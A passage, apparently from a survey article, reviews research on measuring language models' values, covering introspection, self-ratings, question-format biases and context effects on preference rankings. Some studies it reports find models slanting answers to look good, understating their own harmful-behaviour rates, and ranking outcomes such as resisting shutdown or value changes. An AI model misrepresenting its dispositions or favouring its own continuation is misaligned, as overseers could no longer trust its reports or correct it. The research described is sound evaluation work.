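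Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a report to depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and to come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. They did not test the condo experiment, so the stored-fact explanation remains only a possibility there. They did re-examine two other kinds of evidence. In the first, models had learned to predict labels that experimenters derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels just as well. In the second, models had detected when an experimenter tampered with their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt merely told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the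 original test, often classified this as internal tampering too, so they may only have been detecting that something was odd.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a physical difference between models that report accurately and models that don't. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it also arises from the process behind those choices. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on choices like Macbeth's and tested saved copies from different stages of training. The model learned to make the choices before it could describe them well. In an early copy, the weights behind its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model on reports. Two smaller models in the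 same family ended up giving reports somewhat opposite to their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported its weights faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. As a check, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's learned behaviour on the other task came back. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same amount. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score can't show that a particular model's reports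 are false.

These results weaken the stored-fact objection without removing it. If the same stored information about ceilings drives both the choice and the report, the report should usually change when the choices do. Such a report is enough for predicting choices, even if the model never examines its own states in the sense that Singh and colleagues require. A separate stored description would be less useful because it could go out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* found a problem of this kind in four models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they used to do.

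The condo results may also not carry over to values. Macbeth's weight on ceiling height affects every choice the model makes for him. But how often a model gives in to users is a pattern across many answers, and the model need not represent that pattern while producing any one of them. *Strangers to Themselves* offers this difference as a reason why fine-tuning can teach a model to report some things about itself and not others. "I value honesty" is a claim about a pattern across many situations, so it is more like a claim about how often the model gives in to users.

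### Rating a state from 0 to 9

Some researchers ask for a number instead of a description. Anthropic, for example, has had models rate their own sentiment as part of its welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this kind of rating in *Don't Ask*, for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was. These states are not values, but a rating of how much a model values honesty would rely on the same kind of question.

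The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations. After every reply, they asked the model to rate one state, such as happiness, from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it would not affect later turns. They also estimated each state directly from the model's activations, using a measure called a probe. To build the happiness probe, they told a model to answer neutral questions as if happy and then as if sad, and took the difference between its average activations for the two sets of answers. When they pushed a model's activations in the happy direction, a second model usually judged its replies to be happier. The probe therefore measures something related to happiness, though perhaps only the mood of the text.

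The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. When a probe score was one standard deviation higher during the previous reply, the rating averaged 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on which state was rated. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. The relationship was stronger when the model began to answer (0.09 to 0.33), but by then the question had shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. These later probe scores might also reflect the number the model was about to give.

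Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they did not distinguish the states well. The rating was most closely linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and with four probes, chance would give 8. Larger models did no better on this measure, although the study included no models as large as those leading developers now sell.

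### Answers that make a good impression

Some answers about values also sound better than others. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism) and varied how many items a model saw at once. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognise a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. Reversing the wording of the items roughly halved the bias, so a habit of agreeing with statements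 can't explain all of it.

More recent models can still slant their answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) assigned 50 invented personalities to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. The models filled in a questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction improved all nine models' scores on all five traits, a total of 45 shifts. The researchers then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked the models which fitted better. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still statistically significant. The paired answers reflected the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because this version collected half as many responses.

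That experiment measures how far models can slant their answers on request. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests how far they slant them without being asked. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on six evaluations of harmful behaviour. On an evaluation of whether models misuse tools under pressure, they understated their own rates by 42 points on average. When a high rate reflected well on the model, as in answering exam questions correctly, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

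### Asking in the same conversation

A more specific question can do better than a broad one. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a gambling game, and then gave them the task. They repeated this under dozens of combinations of temperature, system prompt and random seed. For each model, they measured whether the settings that produced stronger stated intentions or attitudes also produced more of the matching behaviour:

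| Task | Question and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence honestly | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged +0.40, within the usual range for people's intentions and behaviour. Big Five trait scores predicted almost nothing in either arrangement.

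For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the question and the task were in separate conversations. The models' self-descriptions were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of +0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire seems to have changed what the models did next. Models that had just described how they would handle disagreement acted accordingly, but they acted differently when that description was not in the conversation. A researcher who saw only the results from the single-conversation arrangement would mistake the effect of the question for a stable disposition.

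On implicit bias, a model gave more stereotyped answers in settings where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, and this held in both arrangements. The self-report does predict behaviour here, but in the opposite direction to the stated intention.

The honesty result is the best evidence in this group for asking directly, because most of the correlation between self-description and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. However, those conversations still used matching system prompts, and a prompt that encourages caution could affect both measures. Kocielnik and colleagues also treat the result as provisional, because the design of the task prevented them from running one of their checks. Across all the tasks, only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between separate conversations. Assigning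 the models detailed characters made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link to behaviour.

### What a direct question is good for

Asking a model directly about its values shows how it describes itself. Users will ask about its values too and may rely on the answers, so a developer has reason to check those answers whether or not they predict the model's other behavior.

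A model's answer can also suggest what to test. If a model reports that it puts honesty above kindness, a researcher can write situations in which the two conflict and see which one its choices favour. Plunkett and colleagues propose using self-reports this way, as hypotheses about what drives a model's decisions. The researcher should ask about a specific kind of choice, and do so in a separate conversation from the test.

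When nobody can test how a model behaves, asking it a question can still support a rough forecast. The results in *Strangers to Themselves* favour showing the model the exact situation and asking what a capable AI agent would do. This was about as accurate as asking the model about itself, and the answers were less flattering. The average behaviour of other models predicted the target model's behaviour better than any question did, at +0.53. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is weak evidence by itself. In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, but it did give in, more often in some subjects than in others.

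## Choosing the question format

A researcher who wants more than a self-description has to break "what do you value?" into smaller questions and count the answers, but the format of those questions can hide a preference or create one.

### Ratings, prices and comparisons

A rating scores one option at a time, such as the importance of privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Rating 16 values takes 16 questions, while comparing every pair takes 120. But a model can rate everything as very important, and Okada and colleagues found that ratings are easier to slant than paired choices. However, a comparison doesn't show whether the model likes both options or neither, and a single answer doesn't show how strong the preference is.

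Asking a model for an amount of money should show both how it ranks the options and how strong its preferences are. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such amounts agree with each other. They described what a user wanted to six models and asked how much that user would value various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The preferences were an imagined user's, but the same problem would arise with a model's own. In one format, the model stated the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, it saw two items with listed prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two.

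Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A, listed at $360, and up to $450 for flight B, listed at $380. Flight A would leave the user $40 better off and flight B $70, so B's price could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model estimates that increase at $80 when it is asked to compare the two flights directly, no single set of values fits all three answers.

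Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, answers in the two formats differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88% of comparisons. In 2 to 13%, they clearly favoured different items. Even the best-fitting set of values typically differed from the average answers by 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions were arranged differently, so the larger gap doesn't show that models are worse at judging hotels. The models' inconsistency resembles that of the students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. But Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models were less consistent than the users they stood in for.

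### Allowing "equal" or "it depends"

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how models trade off lives in different countries, and the models seemed to value some lives more than others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. When they asked about the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the scores were fairly uniform. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. Forcing a choice may have created the hierarchy, or it may have revealed one that the midpoint had hidden, because "equal" is the socially acceptable answer to a question about the worth of lives.

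The largest test of neutral answers builds on LitmusValues, a procedure for ranking a model's values. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* They drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. To get a stated ranking, they asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, such as "Which is more important to uphold", for a total of 1,200 questions.

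For the revealed ranking they wrote AIRiskDilemmas, a set of stories that each end in a choice between two actions. They started from 1,040 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model would lie about another AI's intentions to stop people shutting it off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude also listed the values that support each action. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas rated how well the values fit the actions at an average of 4.25 out of 5.

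When a model picks an action, the choice counts as a win for the values labelled as supporting it over those labelled as supporting the other action. Chiu and colleagues used these results to rank the values by Elo score, a chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points. The scores depend on the labels, so if a model exposes the manipulation for some unlisted reason, the choice still counts as a win for truthfulness. When every question forced a choice, the values that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked higher in their stated preferences tended slightly to rank lower in their revealed ones.

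Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the procedure with 24 models and let them answer "equal" or "it depends" in some conditions. They compared the stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is based on rank order and is −1 when one ranking reverses the other:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
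| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Models answered 48% to 100% of the abstract questions neutrally. On the dilemmas, Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while some small Mistral models were neutral almost every time. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that a neutral option removes weak preferences from the stated ranking and leaves those strong enough to affect choices. More capable models also had higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models), but only in the middle condition. A model with a stated ranking could not always apply it. When the researchers put each model's own ranking in its system prompt and told it to follow that order,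 its choices often agreed with the ranking less than before. This happened consistently with the Claude models.

Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking the values, which affects what the correlations mean. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. If 48% of the answers are neutral, about 78 remain per value, but if 95% are neutral, only seven or eight do. The remaining comparisons may also be spread unevenly across the other values. Suppose a model answers "it depends" whenever privacy is involved, except that it chooses privacy over creativity. Privacy then ranks above truthfulness, even if the model chose truthfulness over 13 of the 15 other values, because privacy was chosen in every comparison that counted. The researchers left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but this problem can arise at much lower rates.

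The rise to 0.7 therefore shows that Llama's stated order predicts its choices well when it states one. It doesn't show that more of its choices can be predicted, because an answer of "it depends" gives no prediction to test. The collapse in the last condition isn't evidence that models act against their values either, since a ranking built from the few remaining answers is mostly noise.

Discarding "it depends" answers also treats them as if the model had no preference. A model might answer "it depends" when asked to rank privacy and truthfulness in general, but choose the same way every time it sees a particular case. Its preference depends on the details of the case, which an abstract ranking can't represent.

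### Order and labels

Suppose two models each choose between X and Y many times, with X first in half of the runs:

| | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average for X | Picks whichever is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 15% | 55% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Model 1 mostly picks whichever option comes first, while Model 2 leans slightly towards X in either order. Both models look nearly indifferent when their answers are averaged over the two orders. Twenty runs in each order would be enough to distinguish them. Model 1 would pick X about 19 times when X comes first and about 3 times when it comes second, while Model 2 would pick it about 11 times in each order.

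The Bradley–Terry model can separate the two influences if each option gets a bonus $b$ for coming first. With $u$ as the utility gap between X and Y, the chances of picking X are

$$P(\text{X when first}) = \sigma(u + b), \qquad P(\text{X when second}) = \sigma(u - b)$$

For Model 1, σ equals 95% at 2.94 and 15% at −1.73. Half the sum of these two inputs is $u$ = 0.60 and half their difference is $b$ = 2.34, so position affects its choices about four times as much as the options do. Without the position bonus, Model 1 would pick X 65% of the time. The average of 55% therefore understates its lean towards X, which is stronger than Model 2's.

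This calculation assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair, which may not be true. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias is concentrated on pairs whose options are close in utility. If so, when a model's choice flips with the order, the model probably has little preference between the two options.

Effects of this size are common. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which models chose between texts. The order of the texts determined the choice on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose the second about 89% of the time in another.

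In the extreme case, the content of the options has no influence on the answer. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares this to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. If an examiner swaps the order on half the papers, the student will have chosen each answer exactly half the time. Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 40 answers to each, half in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so each option scored exactly 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options were swapped and picked the same option 93% of the time.

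Opus mostly chose the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would do this on about a third by chance. Opus's rate also depended on how the researchers accessed it, falling from 61% in a subscription command-line tool to 39% through the API, and to 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's rate fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier answers measured a preference for a letter, not that the answers given with reasoning are the models' true values.

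A model that always answers "A" may favour the letter or the first position. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter usually matters more, including a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers randomised the order of the options. A researcher can check which by printing option B above option A in half of the runs. The direction of the bias differs between models, so there is no standard correction to apply afterwards.

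The order of the options can affect whether a model picks a neutral one. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which "unknown" was one of three answers. Reordering the answers barely changed how often the model declined to answer overall, but on 7.8% of the questions it switched between an answer and "unknown". Mahajan and colleagues always listed "equal" third and "it depends" fourth, so some of the neutral answers they recorded may reflect position.

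### Wording

When Chiu and colleagues added definitions of the values to their abstract questions, the rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rankings differed more across their five wordings of the questions (agreement was 0.63 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect). One wording asked which value was more important and another asked which the model acted on in practice, so the models may have treated them as different questions.

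Describing one option as the current situation has a larger effect. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) summarises a study of this by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

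ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Six chatbots answered both versions of each scenario, giving 28,800 answers. They supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6% of the variation, so the tendency was widely shared. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind when giving advice on recipes and home heating.

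Favouring an existing policy isn't necessarily inconsistent. Its existence suggests that somebody once judged it worthwhile, and repealing it has drawbacks. A habit of answering "no" could also contribute, since "no" preserves the status quo whether the question is about repealing an existing policy or adopting a new one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes AI leaning towards "no" in moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded in a logically equivalent way. Asking both whether to keep the policy and whether to repeal it would separate the two explanations.

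### Changing an option step by step

Rewording a question should not change a model's answer, but improving one of the options should make the model more likely to choose it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues had used. They had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making seven levels in total. In an invented example, the levels might range from token to complete protection of a forest. The researchers then compared each level with 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order.

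A model that prefers the forest to a new museum should still prefer it when the protection improves, so the share of choices for the forest should never fall from one step to the next. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves passed this test, with a range from 10% to 80%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could recognise the improvement, but did not consistently take it into account when comparing the forest with a different kind of option.

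The test is strict, because one different answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Most curves did rise overall, and the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation on average. The test is also lenient in one way, since a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but its curves were unusually flat, so part of its success may come from responding less to the changes.

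Mazeika and colleagues argued that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. These results don't support that claim, because GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4. Switching on reasoning raised the full model's score from 41% to 59% and the smallest version's from 25% to 58%, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, from 80% to 71%. With reasoning on, curves about life and species passed 89% of the time, compared with 39% for curves about personal freedom.

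### More repeats or more formats

With 40 answers to a question and a true rate of 50%, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is about 8 percentage points, and with 160 answers it is about 4. But repeated answers at a temperature of 0 are mostly identical, because the model gives its most likely answer each time. Mahajan and colleagues used that setting, which makes the rankings easy to reproduce but makes a 51% preference look the same as a 99% preference.

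Repeating a question does not correct an error that comes from its format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated the size of that error by asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats, five times each. The outcomes included shutdown, human oversight and losing memory between conversations. One format was a forced choice between two outcomes, and in another the model predicted its own forced choice. In two more, the model collected points until the stated downside became too great, with the downside described in numbers in one format and in words in the other. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

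Formats of the same type produced similar rankings. Averaged over all the models, the rankings from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points formats at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical points format and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung warns that the negative correlation could come from a wording error in the verbal format. Even without an error, choosing between two outcomes and giving up points to avoid one may reflect different attitudes.

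Hung then divided the variation in the scores into parts. One part, $v_m$, is how far models differ from one another in ways that hold across formats. Another, $v_f$, is how far those differences change with the format, and $v_e$ is variation between repeats. With $n_f$ formats and $n_r$ repeats, the reliability of a model's profile across the outcomes is

$$G = \frac{v_m}{v_m + \dfrac{v_f}{n_f} + \dfrac{v_e}{n_f n_r}}$$

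The estimates were 0.028 for $v_m$, 0.196 for $v_f$ and 0.328 for $v_e$, so about 88% of the variation between models (0.196 out of 0.224) depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same method gave 28% on average. Five formats with five repeats each give a reliability of 0.35. Doubling the repeats raises it to 0.38, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. With a single format, even unlimited repeats can't raise it above about 0.12. A reliability of 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats with five repeats each.

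These reliabilities are low partly because the models resembled each other. If every model had the same stable preferences, $v_m$ would be zero and so would $G$, however good the questions were. Hung's figures therefore count most strongly against claims that one model's preferences differ from another's. The formats also disagree on the average ranking, which the similarity of the models doesn't explain.

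The result also varied by outcome. Reliability was 0.89 for human oversight, but Hung detected no stable difference between models on weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory or leaving a distressing conversation. These estimates come from five models because the other three gave too many unusable answers. One was Claude, which refused 18% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Refusals also depended on the format. Across all models, the exchange-rate format produced usable answers 72% of the time, compared with 92% for the verbal points format.

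### A procedure

1. Decide which choice the answers should predict, and offer the options the agent would have there. Force a choice only if the real situation would. If the agent could ask for more information or refuse, include that as an option.
2. Ask about each pair in both orders, and vary the labels separately from the positions. Move any neutral option around as well.
3. Start with about 20 runs per order at the temperature the model will use in practice. Look at the two orders separately before averaging them, and record how many pairs flip.
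4. Reword each question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings, and swap which option is the status quo.
5. Make one option clearly better, then clearly worse, and check that the choices move in the right direction against several alternatives.
6. Repeat the study in a different type of format, such as prices instead of choices. Spend any remaining budget here before adding more runs.
7. Report the share of neutral answers, refusals and unusable answers next to the ranking, along with the number of decisive comparisons behind each position in it.

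## Repeating the questions in different tasks and contexts

A researcher who follows all these steps may still be asking the model only direct questions about its preferences. In ordinary use, models make choices during other work, such as drafting an article or fixing code. If a model has stable values, the same preferences should show up in those choices too.

### The case for stable values

The strongest evidence for stable values comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked a language model to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have cost too much, so they started with a random selection and fitted the Thurstone model to the answers. They then asked about pairs that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons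 so far, and fitted the model again.

They also swapped the options and averaged the results from the two orders, so that a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent. GPT-4o's answers give some support for treating this pattern as indifference. It answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000.

A researcher can fit utilities to any set of answers, even random ones, so the test was whether the utilities predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting. They did, and more accurately for larger models. This is better evidence than the orderly prices in the anchoring experiments, because a model answering each question separately has no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

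Other tests gave similar results. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average for the individual candidates. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

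Much of this order could come from common opinion. Almost any text on the subject treats a cured disease as better than a kayak, and a model that has learned this will rank the two consistently. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Such an origin would make the preferences less distinctive, though no less stable.

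To check stability, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them and changed the option labels. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. They also stayed stable when the question followed a long record of a programming task. But the task was unrelated to the choice, and the model had already finished it before the question was asked.

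### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They asked about different numbers of lives $N$ in each country $X$ and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and one life in Japan has a utility 1.15 higher than one life in the United States. The number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life is then

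$$N = e^{1.15/0.5} \approx 10$$

This is close to the rate they report for GPT-4o. They also report that the model would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

A modest effect of context on the answers can halve one of these exchange rates, because the formula puts the utility gap in an exponent. If the gap in the example falls from 1.15 to 0.8, the rate falls from 10 American lives to 5. In the Thurstone model with a denominator of 1, the same change lowers the probability of choosing the Japanese life only from 87% to 79%. The rates also come from forced choices, and the hierarchy of countries largely disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer.

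### Giving the model a writing task

Trhlik and colleagues asked models to choose between options as part of a writing task. They told the model in one line what it was writing (a news article, school essay, Reddit post or vlog script), and in another, after the options, to write the piece and state its choice. A fifth condition had no writing task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before answering and was told not to declare a tie. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models: two sizes of Llama, Qwen3-30B and Mistral Small 4.

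The first experiment compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better vibes. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, have more or less factual answers. The writing task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, the same as the rate across all five models. Individual models ranged from 15 of 60 tests for the smaller Llama to 33 of 60 for Claude.

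Counting significant results doesn't show how large the changes were. In Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of 15 countries, rewording the instructions moved a country by an average of 0.36 places, and never by more than four. Changing the writing task moved it by an average of 1.03 places on the opinion questions, and by up to six, so the typical change was real but modest. The rewording figure includes the factual questions, where rankings hardly move, so the true difference between the two effects is probably a little smaller.

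The task also affected answers to the factual questions, in 31% of tests compared with 40% for opinions. A model's preferences have no bearing on which country has the higher life expectancy, so part of the context effect must come from something else, perhaps how carefully the model reasons in each kind of text. But Trhlik and colleagues found a larger effect on opinions when they measured how far countries in the Global South ranked below those in the Global North on average. This gap varied by 1.9 places between contexts on the opinion questions and by only 0.4 on the factual ones.

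Compared with its own average, every model ranked the Global South higher in a vlog script and the Global North higher when it had no task. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the two on opinion questions was 2.7 places without a task and 0.7 in a vlog script. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues, with 20.3 million comparisons and no such tasks, concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Audits without tasks measure models in the condition where they lean most towards the Global North. Three of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested leaned towards the Global South on opinions overall.

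The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including money, disasters, AI systems gaining power, and deaths prevented in seven world regions. The set was small enough to ask about all 1,225 pairs. The rankings from different contexts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. On average, an outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50.

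Both figures can be true because the correlation mostly reflects large differences in utility. Nuclear war stays near the bottom in every context, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease ranks far above it. Changes of rank happen mainly among outcomes with similar utilities, such as saving a life in one region or another. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes involved preventing a death or adding a year of healthy life in a particular place, and models differed considerably in how consistently they ranked these. The correlation between two contexts' rankings of the 14 fell as low as 0.42 for Qwen but never below 0.96 for Claude.

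Trhlik and colleagues also call self-preservation one of the least stable areas, but that category had only four outcomes, including stopping an attempt to shut the model down and stopping a change to its values. With four items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Three of the five models ranked the four outcomes in the same order in every context. Claude's lowest correlation was 0.8, and Mistral's was 0.4. In the full ranking of 50 outcomes, these four moved an average of 2.7 places between contexts, close to the average of 2.5 for all outcomes.

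### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues found that, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. They conclude that an exchange rate describes a model in a particular context, not the model in general. The conclusion is plausible, but the rankings support it better than this figure does.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they calculated exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If preventing a death has a utility of 2.4 in one region and 2.0 in another, the rate is 1.2 lives. But this is a number of lives only if saving two lives has twice the utility of saving one, and on the logarithmic curve it doesn't. With a slope of 0.5, the curve gives $e^{0.4/0.5}$, or about 2.2 lives, for the same two utilities.

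Dividing also makes every rate depend on the zero point. Suppose the only thing that changes between two contexts is that the model dislikes the status quo more in a Reddit post. "No change" then falls by 0.5 relative to everything else. Since its utility has to stay at zero, all the other utilities rise by 0.5:

| | No task | Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of preventing a death | 2.0 | 2.5 |
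| Utility of saving 100 dogs | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Utility of receiving $1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Death divided by dogs | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Death divided by $1 | 20 | 4.2 |

The gaps between the three outcomes are the same in both columns, so the model would make the same choices between them. Yet the exchange rate between a death and a dollar changes almost fivefold, because the utility of a dollar is close to zero. Something similar happened with Mistral, whose preferences in Reddit posts were strongly against the status quo. Small denominators may also explain the most extreme changes, which were at least 38-fold for one pair in twenty, averaged over the models.

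Chance alone also makes the largest of five measurements bigger than the smallest. If each context's rate had a random error of about 20%, the largest would typically be about 1.6 times the smallest even if context had no effect. An error of about 40% would be needed to produce the reported ratio of 2.47. Each outcome appeared in 980 answers per context, so errors that large seem unlikely except where a utility is close to zero. But Trhlik and colleagues don't report a comparison figure for repeats within one context. A researcher could get one from their published data by drawing five random resamples from the no-task answers, fitting utilities to each, and calculating the same ratio.

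The results also depend on whether the model reasons before it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues had asked for a single letter. When Trhlik and colleagues asked Qwen for an immediate answer, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36, which a random error of only 13% could produce. The rankings still changed, with 28 of the 50 outcomes moving significantly, compared with 35 when Qwen reasoned first. In the country experiment, removing the reasoning increased the effect of context. Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly between contexts in 41 of 60 tests, up from 22. Context therefore affects choices even without reasoning, and the tests behind the rankings allowed for random variation, but how much context changes exchange rates remains uncertain.

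### A preference or a voice

A speechwriter may write different things for different clients without changing their own opinions. Similarly, a model asked for a Reddit post may write what a Reddit user would be likely to say. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, but a vlog script still has to be in the first person for the user who will read it out. When the instructions ask which country "you" prefer, "you" could mean the model or the user.

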